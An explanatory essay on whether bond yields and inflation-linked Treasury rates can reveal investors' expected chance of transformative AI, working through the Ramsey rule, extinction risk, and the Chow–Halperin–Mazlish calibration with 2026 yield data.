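# Can Financial Markets Price Transformative AI, and Would Hedge Funds Correct Them if They Did Not?

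## What does it mean for a price to reflect an expectation?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change human life about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the term this informal meaning in 2016. If such a technology arrived, most long-lived assets would be worth something very different from their price today. A government bond due in thirty years might be repaid to people many times richer than its buyers, or there might be nobody left to repay. Since 2023 several economists have tried to infer from the current prices of long-lived assets what chance of transformative AI investors are allowing for. Other economists think this inference fails. Most investors may also not have thought about transformative AI, in which case it matters whether hedge funds, whose business includes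 trading against prices they believe to be wrong, would correct the error.

The informal definition is too loose to calculate with, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, split it into two cases. Aligned transformative AI is technology that makes world GDP grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI is technology that causes human extinction. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with nearly forty at the 1.8% they take as normal. They call the 30% figure only a rough approximation. Both cases are crude and leave out many possibilities in between, such as AI that adds one point to growth or AI that leaves people alive but powerless. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use a wider definition that covers any AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards,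 whether through consumption or through the risk of extinction.

### One bond in numbers

A bond is a promise of fixed payments on fixed dates. In November 2021 the US Treasury sold a 30-year bond with a coupon (the yearly interest payment) of 1.875%. The owner of $1,000 of it receives $18.75 a year until November 2051 and then the $1,000 back. Its price is the sum of those payments, each one discounted for the wait:

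$$P=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t}{(1+y)^t}$$

Here $C_t$ is the payment in year $t$, $T$ is the last year, and $y$ is the yield, the one yearly rate that makes the sum equal the price. The yield is therefore the yearly return to a buyer who holds the bond to the end. Buyers at the auction accepted a yield of 1.94%. At that yield, the formula gives a price of $985, assuming for simplicity that coupons are paid once a year (the real bond pays half every six months).

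Richter (2026), in *A Wild Week for 10-Year & 30-Year Treasury Yields!*, reports that on 24 September 2026 the Treasury bought some of these bonds back at 50.6 cents on the dollar, or $506 for each $1,000. The promised payments had not changed, so the fall in the price was also a rise in the yield, to about 5.6% with 25 years left to run.

A bond's duration is roughly the percentage its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point (100 basis points). At a yield of 5.6%, this bond has a duration of about 17. If its yield rose to 6.6%, the formula would give a price of $429, a fall of 15% rather than 17%, because the relationship between price and yield is curved, and duration approximates it with a straight line. The error is serious for large moves: the duration at the auction was nearer 23, and multiplying 23 by the later rise in yield predicts a loss of more than 80%, when the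 actual loss was about half. Even so, any news that changes the yields investors demand over decades, including news about AI, affects a long bond's price much more than a short one's.

### Real rates

The yields discussed so far are nominal, meaning they are not adjusted for inflation. A lender who earns 5% while prices rise by 3% can buy about 2% more at the end of the year, and that 2% is the real interest rate. Arguments about transformative AI nearly always concern real rates, because they are about how much people will be able to consume.

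For most of history, economists had to estimate real interest rates by guessing how much inflation lenders expected. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) make this guess unnecessary. The Treasury adjusts the principal of these bonds in line with the consumer price index, and at maturity it repays the adjusted or the original principal, whichever is greater, according to the notes to *10-Year 0-1/8% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Note, Due 7/15/2026* on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The yield on TIPS is therefore a real interest rate that anyone can look up.

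A price is an imperfect measure of expectations. Breakeven inflation, the gap between an ordinary Treasury yield and the TIPS yield of the same maturity, should show the inflation that investors expect. The ten-year gap was 2.15% at an auction on 19 November 2026 (*US-Anleihen*, 2026), while consumer prices had risen 3.7% in the year to September. David Enna, who writes the specialist site Tipswatch, called 2.15% highly unlikely as a forecast of inflation and attributed it to that week's market turmoil. He may be wrong, but his doubts show that specialists do not always accept breakeven inflation as an expectation, even though traders routinely read it that way.

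A further complication with long bonds is the term premium, the extra yield that investors want for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones. On 23 November 2026, TIPS yielded 2.78% at ten years and 3.19% at thirty. Some of that difference may be term premium and some may be an expectation of higher real rates in the 2040s, but nobody can observe the split directly.

### The chance of an event and the value of money if it happens

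Discounting at a single rate works for a Treasury bond because its payments are the same in every possible future. A share or an insurance policy pays more in some futures than in others, and a dollar is worth more to people in futures where they are poorer. This is why a homeowner will pay more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire.

Economists capture this with the stochastic discount factor, the weight that investors put today on one dollar (after inflation) paid at a given date and in a given state of the world. Write it as $M$, and the asset's uncertain payment as $Y$. Then the price is

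$$P=E[M\times Y]$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all possible futures, each counted according to its probability. So probability enters the price only after multiplication by $M$.

Suppose a claim pays $1 in ten years if aligned transformative AI has arrived by then, and nothing otherwise. Investors think the chance is 10%. They also expect to be so rich in that future that they give a dollar there a weight of only 0.2. The claim costs two cents. Anyone who read the price as a probability would conclude that investors saw a 2% chance, and would be out by a factor of five. (A claim that paid in a deep slump, with the same 10% chance and a weight of 1.5, would cost fifteen cents and mislead in the other direction.)

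As a made-up example, suppose a bond pays $1 in ten years whatever happens, and the weight on a dollar in an ordinary future is 0.80. With no chance of transformative AI, the bond costs 80 cents and yields 2.3% a year. Two investors who worry about AI for opposite reasons could agree on a lower price.

| Belief about the next ten years | Ordinary future | AI future | Bond price | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
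| 10% chance of a boom | 0.90 × 0.80 | 0.10 × 0.20 | 0.74 | 3.1% |
| 7.5% chance of extinction | 0.925 × 0.80 | 0.075 × 0 | 0.74 | 3.1% |

A third investor who gives AI no chance but is somewhat more impatient than the others could put a weight of 0.74 on the ordinary future and arrive at the same price. An observer cannot tell from the bond's price alone which of the three beliefs produced it. To infer a probability from the price, the observer needs a theory of $M$. The usual one is the Euler equation, which links interest rates to impatience, the risk of death and expected growth in consumption.

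Economists normally assume that $M$ is above zero in every state, so the zero in the table is unusual. If $M$ were zero in some state, an investor could get for free a payment that is sometimes worth having. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the assumption can fail here, either because nobody is left to spend the money or because everyone already has all they could want. A claim that paid out only after extinction would be worthless whether the chance of extinction were 1% or 90%, so its price could not reveal that chance. Extinction risk can, however, lower the price of assets that pay while people are alive. The risk of an ordinary disaster, such as a depression, has the opposite effect on a safe bond. The survivors would be poor and $M$ would be high, which raises the bond's price and lowers its yield.

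The formula also explains why so much of this literature is about government bonds rather than AI companies' shares. If the payment is a certain dollar, $Y$ drops out and the price is the average of $M$. A share price can move because $M$ changed or because expected profits changed, and the price alone does not show which.

### Efficient prices and correct prices

The discussion so far assumes that investors have thought carefully about the future. The standard starting point for asking whether they have is the efficient market hypothesis. The hypothesis is that prices already incorporate the available information (usually, all public information), so nobody who trades on that information can expect to earn systematically more than a fair reward for the risk.

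A price can reflect an expectation without being correct. An asset's fundamental value is the discounted value of its future payments, worked out from the best information there is. An efficient price is the best estimate of that value that public information allows, but it can still be far from that value. In their January 2023 essay, which preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish defend market efficiency as a reasonable starting assumption and write in the same passage that "the current price is almost certainly wrong." They claim that nobody knows in which direction.

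The people who bought the Treasury bond in 2021 lost half their money, but their loss does not prove the 2021 price was inefficient. Proving it would take evidence, available in November 2021, from which a trader could have expected the fall after allowing for the risk of being wrong. Likewise, if transformative AI arrives in 2032, the bond prices of 2026 will look absurd but may still have been efficient.

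Testing the hypothesis is harder still because of the joint hypothesis problem, which Chow and colleagues credit to the economist Eugene Fama, writing in 1970. To test whether prices are right given the information, a researcher needs a model of fair value, which in practice means a model of $M$. If market prices differ from the model's, either the market is inefficient or the model is wrong, and the test cannot show which.

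With zero chance of transformative AI, the model in the 2023 essay gives a real interest rate of 2.8%, but the actual 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. If the model were accurate, Treasury bonds would have been badly overpriced even before considering AI. Chow and colleagues say instead that the model is radically simple, omits things such as precautionary saving (saving against uncertainty), and is useful mainly for estimating how much AI would *change* the rate. That seems fair, but anyone who dislikes what the model implies about AI can also say that the model is at fault and the market is fine.

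### Hedge funds, arbitrage and bets

Someone who knows that a price is wrong can make money by trading, and the trading pushes the price towards value. Hedge funds are among the investors best placed to do this. A hedge fund is a private pool of money, raised mostly from institutions and wealthy individuals, whose managers usually take a yearly fee and a share of the profits. Regulators restrict hedge funds less than funds sold to the general public, which leaves them freer to use leverage, meaning that they borrow to hold positions larger than their own capital. A fund with $10 of its own and $90 borrowed owns $100 of assets, and a 10% fall in their price wipes out its capital.

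They also take short positions, trades that gain when a price falls. To short a bond, a fund borrows it, sells it, and later buys it back to return to the lender. A fund that had shorted the Treasury bond at $985 in 2021 and bought it back at $506 would have gained $479, less about $84 in coupons owed to the lender and any fee for the loan. (It would have gained that whatever drove yields up. The profit would be no evidence that the fund had been right about AI, if AI had been its reason.)

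In the strict sense, arbitrage is profit without risk. Dealers can split a Treasury bond into its separate payments and sell each one. If the payments sold for $510 in total while the bond cost $506, a dealer could buy the bond, sell the payments at the same moment, and keep $4 whatever happened afterwards. Gaps like that close quickly because dealers can profit from them without having to predict the future.

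People who write about hedge funds use "arbitrage" more loosely, for any trade against a price that the trader thinks is wrong. Shorting long-term bonds because one expects transformative AI is arbitrage in this sense. Chow and colleagues, who suggest the trade to readers who expect it soon, say it is not arbitrage in the technical sense. Yields may fall before they rise, and the fund may run out of money or lenders in the meantime. Economists call such costs and risks the limits to arbitrage. Because of them, a price can stay wrong even when some well-funded traders know it is.

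### Early forecasts and modest rates

The dispute began with a mismatch between AI forecasts and bond yields. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, who compares trends in computing power with estimates of the human brain's computation, put the median date for transformative AI at 2040. A survey of machine-learning researchers that year gave a median in the late 2050s for AI that outperforms people at every task. Both dates fell within the life of bonds then on sale, and both forecasts implied a substantial chance of an earlier arrival. Yet in the autumn of 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, and American 30-year real yields were also below zero. Chow and colleagues argued that the prospect of either a boom or extinction should have made real rates high, so either the forecasters or the market must be wrong.

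Real rates have since risen sharply. FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) gives a monthly average of −0.44% for November 2021 and 2.73% for May 2026, and by late November 2026 the figure was the 3.19% quoted above. Chow and colleagues argue that a growing belief in transformative AI should raise real rates, but several other things raise them too, and analysts disagree about how much each has contributed. ING, a Dutch bank, attributes about a fifth of the recent rise in long-dated yields to AI, most of it to hopes of growth, according to Financial Express' *Why US Treasury yields are hitting levels not seen in decades*. Christian Stracke of the bond manager PIMCO names AI companies' demand for capital as the main cause. Robin Brooks of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Collection Industry News' *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's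 true fears about U.S. debt*, blames US government debt rather than AI.

Even if Stracke's explanation is right, it would be weak evidence that investors expect 30% growth, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centres raise interest rates whether or not anyone expects such growth, just as railway companies could have done. But Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields, both real and nominal, fell around the 30 dates they examined between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading laboratories released major AI models. The declines were concentrated around the releases after which forecasters predicted that general AI would arrive sooner.

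## Why would expected growth or extinction raise interest rates?

The fall in yields around AI releases is puzzling only if good news about AI should raise them. Chow and colleagues argued that it should in a January 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which they turned into a working paper that November and last revised in June 2026. Their central claim has remained that long-term real rates will rise a lot if people expect either rapid growth or extinction. It appears in the abstract of the December 2024 version, which Climateerinvest's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025) reproduces. Both halves of the claim depend on how people divide their spending between the present and the future.

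### One household and two years

Take a household that has $100 to spend this year and expects to have $102 next year, with no inflation. It can lend or borrow at an interest rate $r$. If it lends a dollar, it loses the satisfaction of spending that dollar now and gains the satisfaction of spending $1+r$ dollars next year. It will go on lending, or borrowing, until the loss and the gain are equal:

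$$u'(C_0)=\frac{1}{1+\rho}\,(1+r)\,u'(C_1)$$

Here $C_0$ and $C_1$ are spending this year and next, and $u'$ is marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from one more dollar. The rate $\rho$ measures impatience, or how much less the household cares about satisfaction a year away. The equation is the Euler equation for one year without uncertainty. It is equivalent to the last section's pricing formula, with the weight $M$ on a dollar next year equal to $u'(C_1)$ divided by $(1+\rho)\,u'(C_0)$.

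An extra dollar matters less to people who already have more, so marginal utility falls as spending rises. Economists usually write $u'(C)=C^{-\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. With $\sigma=1$, doubling a household's spending halves the value of an extra dollar; with $\sigma=2$, it cuts the value to a quarter. If $g$ is the growth of spending from one year to the next, the Euler equation becomes

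$$1+r=(1+\rho)(1+g)^{\sigma}$$

and when the rates are small this is close to the Ramsey rule, $r=\rho+\sigma g$.

Chow and colleagues set $\rho=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$. Growth of 2% then gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. No real rate in the data they collected was above 5%.

So far we have only found the interest rate at which the household would be content to spend its income as it comes. To see why the market rate should move to that level, suppose the household learns that it will have $130 next year instead of $102, while the rate is still 3%. A dollar lent now would return $1.03 next year, but because the household will be 30% richer by then, that $1.03 is worth only about as much to it as 78 cents of spending today. The household would therefore rather borrow about $14 and spend $114 this year.

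One household can do this, but if everyone expects the same boom, everyone wants to borrow and nobody wants to lend, and the goods they want to buy do not exist yet. The interest rate has to rise until people stop wanting to borrow, which happens at 31% in this example. The whole argument depends on people's wish to spread their spending evenly over time, which economists call consumption smoothing.

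Businesses would also push rates up. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in a 2026 speech that AI would raise companies' demand for capital and that households expecting higher wages would save less. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, quote him as having raised his long-run estimate of the real rate "modestly" for this reason. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expects AI to lower production costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep interest rates lower. Part of this disagreement is about timing. A central bank can hold real rates away from their long-run level while prices and wages are slow to adjust, and the Ramsey rule describes rates after that adjustment.

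The predicted interest rate depends heavily on $\sigma$, whose value is poorly known. The working paper uses the same letter for its inverse, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (how readily people shift spending between years when the interest rate changes). Chow and colleagues put the usual range for that elasticity at 0.2 to 2, so $\sigma$ as used here lies between 0.5 and 5. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, growth of 30% gives a rate of 16%. If it is 5, ordinary growth of 2% gives 11%, which is far above what investors actually earn on safe bonds, so the simple rule must be incomplete when $\sigma$ is that high.

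### Extinction

A household that may not be alive next year has less reason to save for it. If the chance of extinction over the year is $\delta$, the household multiplies next year's satisfaction by the chance of survival, $1-\delta$. A 1% risk therefore raises the interest rate by about one point, almost exactly as an extra point of impatience would, which is why Chow and colleagues include extinction risk in $\rho$. A 10% risk in the coming year would raise the rate in the example from 3% to about 14%.

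It may seem implausible that people who fear the end of the world would borrow heavily, since they will have to repay the debt if the world does not end. But the Euler equation already allows for this. At an interest rate of 3%, the household with a 10% risk of extinction would want to borrow only about $5 on top of its $100, because nine times in ten it will have to pay the money back. The rate rises sharply because everyone wants to borrow that $5 at once. (If most people ignore the risk, the effect is smaller, and it then depends on how much money the worried people control.)

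The extinction argument needs fewer assumptions than the growth argument. Chow and colleagues found that a higher risk of death raised real rates in every class of model they considered, including those with borrowing limits or overlapping generations. Growth raises rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable. If people care only about how much they have compared with their neighbours, or if new products keep extra dollars as useful as before, 30% growth would not change the rate. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that "economic growth" is not one thing. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) even describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate drops to near zero.

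### Disasters that people survive

As noted in the last section, a catastrophe that leaves survivors lowers safe rates. The table shows by how much for the same household, with $\rho=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$, assuming each event has a 2% chance of happening next year. If the event doesn't happen, the household has its usual $102.

| Event with a 2% chance | Spending next year if it happens | Safe real rate |
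|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.0% |
| Boom | $130 | 3.5% |
| Disaster with survivors | $60 | 1.6% |
| Extinction | nobody is left to spend | 5.1% |

Households that fear a disaster buy bonds in advance because survivors with $60 would badly need the money. This buying pushes the yield down. The boom raises the rate less than extinction does because people in a boom still value a dollar somewhat.

The economist Robert Barro is closely associated with the idea of rare disasters because of his 2006 paper on twentieth-century asset markets. Economists have used the idea to explain the equity premium puzzle, which is that shares have earned much more than safe bonds, by a margin that standard models cannot easily explain. Shares do badly in a depression or a war while safe bonds keep paying, so investors want a large reward for holding shares. Chow and colleagues point out that extinction cannot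 help explain this puzzle, because it wipes out shares and bonds alike.

This distinction makes it hard to turn surveys about AI risk into predictions for bond yields. In the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question combines two outcomes that could move yields in opposite directions. If AI left people alive but poor and powerless, and their bonds still paid, fear of that future would lower safe yields today. If AI also destroyed governments' ability to pay, the bonds would not be safe, and their yields might rise as a result.

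Ordinary uncertainty about growth works like a mild version of disaster risk. If growth is uncertain and follows a lognormal distribution (roughly, a bell curve for growth rates), the Ramsey rule gains a third term:

$$r=\rho+\sigma g-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$$

People save more when the future is less certain, because bad outcomes count for more than good ones. Suppose investors expect 30% growth with a standard deviation of 20 points. The last term then lowers the rate by 2 points if $\sigma=1$ and by 18 points if $\sigma=3$. The growth itself raises the rate by more, 30 points if $\sigma=1$ and 90 points if $\sigma=3$.

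With slower growth, uncertainty can cancel most of the effect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate that technology companies' spending on AI would be justified by long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. In the plain Ramsey rule with $\sigma=1$, raising growth from 2% to 7% would add five percentage points to the interest rate. In their model, which treats people's dislike of risk separately from their wish to smooth spending, the safe rate rises by only about half a point. Someone could therefore believe in a very large AI boom and still expect bond yields to move little, if they were uncertain enough about it.

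### Do real rates rise when people expect growth?

The Ramsey rule is standard theory, but economists disagree about how well it fits the data. Chow and colleagues offer two main kinds of evidence for the rule.

They started with inflation-linked bonds from the United States (from 1999), Britain (1985), Australia (1995) and Canada (1991). For each country they compared the real yield on the last trading day of every year with average GDP growth over the life of the bond, which was 10, 15 or 20 years. Higher yields came before faster growth. They did not test this formally, and they advise caution because growth and yields both change slowly, the four economies tend to move together, and the periods overlap. Because of this overlap, the roughly 14 yearly points in the ten-year American data available in 2023 covered only 23 years of growth, or about two separate decades.

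Their more careful evidence uses ten-year forecasts of inflation, GDP growth and consumption growth for 89 countries from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters. They measured real rates in two ways, using yields on inflation-linked bonds where these existed and ordinary yields minus forecast inflation for the larger group of countries, and regressed each measure on forecast growth. They also subtracted an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insurance against each government's default.

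In the November 2023 draft of the paper, a country whose forecast growth was one percentage point higher had a real rate about 0.6 points higher on inflation-linked bonds, and about 0.2 points higher on the broader measure. Chow and colleagues trust the regressions on changes more, because a constant error in measuring a country's rate drops out. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by a point, real rates rose by 0.53 points on average, and the effect was positive in every version. That number is $\sigma$ in the Ramsey rule. If it held from 2% growth to 30%, real rates would rise by about 15 points instead of the 28 in the worked example.

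The estimate is decent evidence that higher expected growth raises interest rates in normal times, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in an AI boom. It comes from small revisions to forecasts of ordinary growth, and transformative AI would mean a revision fifty times larger. The regressions leave out any case in which forecast growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, because the interest-rate data are noisy in volatile periods. Putting those cases back does not change the signs, and most of the results stay significant. Growth forecasts also explain little of the movement in rates, at most 10% in the regressions on changes.

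Correlations like these do not establish causation, because another factor, such as a change in how much people save as they age, could move both growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues planned to address this using patents. Announcements of valuable new patents should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates, so if real rates rise afterwards, growth expectations are probably the cause. The introduction to the 2023 draft lists this among the paper's results, but the section on it contains only a one-sentence statement of the finding and the words "In progress", with no estimates. Chow and colleagues claim a causal effect in the abstract of the December 2024 version. Andrews and Farboodi describe the cross-country result in the June 2026 version as a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and realised growth.

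*Macroeconomic news and real interest rates*, a paper from outside this group, offers some support. It examines how the yield on ten-year TIPS responded to nearly three dozen kinds of economic announcement. The yield rose after surprisingly good figures for a handful of them, including labour productivity growth, the kind of growth AI would be expected to bring. Traders may have been reacting partly to what they thought the Federal Reserve would do next, but that should affect a ten-year real yield less than a short-term rate.

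### Why other economists find a weak link

Several studies have instead found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi list work by James Hamilton and co-authors (2016), Claudio Borio and co-authors (2017), Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West (2019), and Kenneth Rogoff and co-authors (2024). According to Andrews and Farboodi, these studies used shorter-term interest rates than Chow and colleagues did, different proxies for expected inflation, or both.

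The United States first sold inflation-linked bonds in 1997, so studies of longer periods have to estimate the inflation that lenders expected. Researchers usually predict it from recent inflation. According to Chow and colleagues, in September 2023, when American inflation was 3.7% and falling, this method would have forecast 3.7% for the following year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. A bond yielding 5% would have a real rate of 1.3% under the first forecast and 2.3% under the second. They estimate that growth forecasts would have to change by about two percentage points to move the real rate that much.

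The criticism is good, but it explains some of the contrary findings better than others. Random errors in measuring the real rate would make its link with growth look weaker, but would not normally make it look negative. That requires errors related to growth, and default risk is a likely source of them. In the 2010s, Greek bonds had high yields because investors feared that Greece would not pay, while its economy was shrinking. Treating that yield as a safe rate makes high rates appear to go with low growth. Wars can distort estimates in the same way, and Chow and colleagues suspect that this is why estimated real rates jump during the Napoleonic wars.

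Short-term rates also reflect monetary policy. When a central bank raises its rate to fight inflation, it slows the economy for a year or two, so high real rates are followed by weak growth. Studies of short-term rates may pick up this effect even if the Ramsey rule holds perfectly over 20 years. This is a good reason to prefer long-term bonds, which are also the bonds that matter for the AI argument.

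The long studies do cover many more separate episodes of fast and slow growth, an advantage that better measurement cannot replace. Most of the inflation-linked data come from a few decades in which real rates and growth were both drifting down, so the two would be correlated whether or not one caused the other. Christensen and Rudebusch list slower productivity growth as only one of the causes economists usually give for the long fall in real rates before 2020, alongside ageing populations, cheaper capital goods and heavy saving by emerging economies. Rogoff (2024) describes Lawrence Summers's theory of secular stagnation, which also paired very low rates with slow growth but attributed both to a lack of global demand. The same data fit Summers's theory and the Ramsey rule, which make different predictions about what happens when growth speeds up.

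If investors can lend anywhere, the real interest rate in one country depends largely on world growth, so comparing each country's rate with its own growth will understate the link between the two. Silicon Continent's *r without g* uses the framework of a Jackson Hole conference paper by Adrien Auclert and co-authors to warn that an AI boom elsewhere could raise European interest rates even if Europe adopted AI slowly and grew little.

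The economist Tyler Cowen describes it as conventional wisdom that interest rates fall as countries become richer and more productive, because there is more wealth to lend and lending becomes safer. He expects AI to break this pattern and raise real rates for a considerable time. The conventional wisdom conflicts with the Ramsey rule less than it seems to, because the rule includes how fast people are getting richer but not how rich they already are. A wealthy country that grows slowly should therefore have low rates.

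### Do people save less when they expect to die sooner?

Nobody has an independent measure of how the risk of human extinction has changed over time, so we can't compare it with interest rates. In their 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues reported "essentially zero" direct evidence on whether extinction risk affects interest rates. They turned instead to studies of people whose own life expectancy had changed.

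In Malawi, Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler compared places and times with and without access to a new AIDS treatment. Where it was available, people expected to live longer, saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment by Alberto Ciancio and co-authors, also in Malawi, people who had been too pessimistic about how long they would live put more into farming and livestock after researchers gave them accurate information. Emily Oster and co-authors studied Americans at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to about 60. Those who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In American survey data, people who expect to die young save less, even after allowing for income, attitudes to risk and cognitive ability.

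These results make it hard to argue that people ignore how long they expect to live when they plan. The Malawian studies are stronger evidence because people's access to the treatment and information did not depend on how much they wanted to save. But linking these findings to the interest rate on a government bond takes several more steps.

Evidence about education and livestock may not apply to lending. A student who leaves college because of Huntington's disease gives up an investment that would have died with her, which does not show that she would also lend less money. People who die individually usually leave heirs, and many save for their children. Extinction would remove that motive, so its effect on saving might be larger than these studies suggest. But a patient with a diagnosis has far more reason to change her plans than an investor who has read that some researchers put the risk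 from AI at 10%.

When a few thousand people in Malawi save more, the world's interest rate does not move, and the studies cannot show how far it would move if everyone did the same. Evidence on whole populations is thin. Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney studied Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, when deaths in childbirth fell suddenly, and found that each extra year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3%. Their study covers a large group responding to a real change in its chances of survival, but the response it measures is again schooling.

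The closest thing to a test involving a shared catastrophe is the fear of nuclear war, and the evidence is confusing. Chow and colleagues' essay mentions a small set of papers in which people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. Their working paper from later that year says most studies found that these people saved more, though a comparison of 19 rich countries found the opposite. Either result would make sense, because most people would probably have expected a nuclear war to leave survivors, who would need savings.

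## What chance of transformative AI do interest rates imply?

If we accept the Euler equation, we can use it to calculate the interest rate implied by a given probability of transformative AI, or the probability that investors seem to be allowing for at a given interest rate. In their 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues calculated interest rates from probabilities, using a model simple enough to rebuild with a calculator.

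### Pricing a 30-year bond

Suppose a bond pays $1, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years and nothing before then. Its buyers have the preferences of the household in the last section, with $\rho=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$ (log utility). Their spending grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. At the end of each year, there is a 2% chance that it arrives, if it hasn't already. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that it causes extinction. If humanity survives, spending grows by 30% in every later year.

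An ordinary year of waiting multiplies the weight on a future dollar by $D=1/(1.01\times1.018)=0.973$. A boom year multiplies it by $B=1/(1.01\times1.30)=0.762$. With $p$ for the yearly arrival probability, the price is

$$P=(1-p)^{30}D^{30}+0.85\,p\sum_{k=1}^{30}(1-p)^{k-1}D^{k}B^{30-k}$$

The part before the plus sign covers futures in which AI never arrives. The sum covers futures in which AI arrives at the end of year $k$ and people survive, living through $k$ ordinary years and then $30-k$ boom years. Futures that end in extinction add nothing to the total.

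If $p$ is zero, the bond costs 43.4 cents and yields 2.8%. If $p$ is 2%, the price falls to 25.7 cents and the yield rises to 4.6%. Futures without AI contribute 23.7 cents of that lower price, and the booms contribute 2.0 cents.

The yield has gone up by 1.8 points, close to the 2% yearly probability of arrival, because the bond is worth so little after either kind of arrival. If AI arrives ten years before the bond matures, people are nearly 14 times richer when they get their dollar, so with log utility the dollar is worth about a fourteenth as much to them. Arrivals that people survive have a combined probability of 39% but contribute only two cents, or 8%, of the bond's price, and two thirds of that comes from arrivals in the last five years. For the buyer, a 2% yearly chance of AI is therefore almost the same as a 2% yearly chance that the bond becomes worthless. Lenders would want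 about two extra points of interest for that risk, and they accept slightly less because the bond keeps some value if people survive.

Whether the AI is aligned hardly affects the yield, for the same reason. In this example, raising the chance of extinction on arrival from 0% to 100% adds only about a third of a percentage point. Chow and colleagues found that the same change moved the rate from 5.8% to 6.3% in their version.

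### The 2023 calibration

Chow and colleagues smoothed Cotra's forecast into a yearly chance of 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052, rather than using a constant 2%. They took the 15% risk of extinction from the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that has since closed. Their model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without AI. That increase of about three percentage points is close to the 3.3% average of the yearly chances, so the rule of thumb holds here too.

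They also varied the date.

| Chance of transformative AI, as of early 2023 | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 45% by 2043 (from Cotra's forecast) | about 3 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |

A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years is about 13% a year, and a 50% chance within ten years is about 7% a year. In each case, the model raises the interest rate by nearly the same number of percentage points. Adding a 20% chance of economic stagnation by 2053 reduces the effect of Cotra's forecast from about three points to 2.1, because fear of stagnation makes people save.

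The actual 30-year rate at the time was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years, and that investors did not seem to expect it as early as Cotra's dates either. The ten-year conclusion is well supported, since an extra 6.5 or 13 points would be obvious in a rate that had never gone above 5% in their data. There is less support for the conclusion about Cotra's dates, because the model's rate was already 1.2 points too high before accounting for AI, and an error of that size could hide the whole effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

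### Running the model backwards in 2026

Real yields are now much higher. The Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026) lists TIPS yields on 4 August 2026 of 2.40% at 10 years, 2.75% at 20 and 2.96% at 30. By 23 November the 10-year yield was 2.78% and the 30-year yield 3.19%. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that a few days earlier the Treasury sold 10-year TIPS at 2.903%, the highest auction yield at that maturity since July 2002.

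The chance of transformative AI implied by the 3.19% rate depends on what the rate would be without AI. In the model, that rate is 2.8%, which leaves less than 0.4 percentage points for AI and implies a 0.4% chance of arrival each year, or 12% by 2056. An alternative is the neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. The New York Fed estimated it at 1.65% for the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Why is the US bond market under pressure?* If the rate without AI is 1.65%, AI accounts for about 1.5 points, and the implied chance of arrival by 2056 is 41%.

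Part of the 3.19% may also be term premium. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* gives an estimate of 0.90 points for ten-year Treasuries on 17 August, the highest of the year to that point, and 0.73 points at the end of the month. Some of that is payment for inflation risk, which TIPS holders do not bear, but a 30-year bond usually carries a larger premium than a ten-year one. Subtracting 0.73 points from the 30-year TIPS yield is a rough correction, but it shows how much the implied chance of transformative AI depends on the premium.

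The table applies the bond formula to the 3.19% yield under different assumptions. Every case assumes 30% growth after aligned AI arrives and a 15% risk of extinction. Where the rate without AI is 1.65%, some force outside the Ramsey rule, such as precautionary saving, has to account for the gap between that rate and the one the rule gives.

| σ | Real rate without AI | Term premium removed | Yearly arrival probability | Chance by 2056 |
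|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% (Ramsey rule) | none | 0.4% | 12% |
| 1 | 2.8% (Ramsey rule) | 0.73 points | below zero | – |
| 1 | 1.65% (New York Fed) | none | 1.7% | 41% |
| 1 | 1.65% (New York Fed) | 0.73 points | 0.9% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 1.65% (New York Fed) | none | 2.0% | 46% |
| 2 | 1.65% (New York Fed) | none | 1.6% | 39% |
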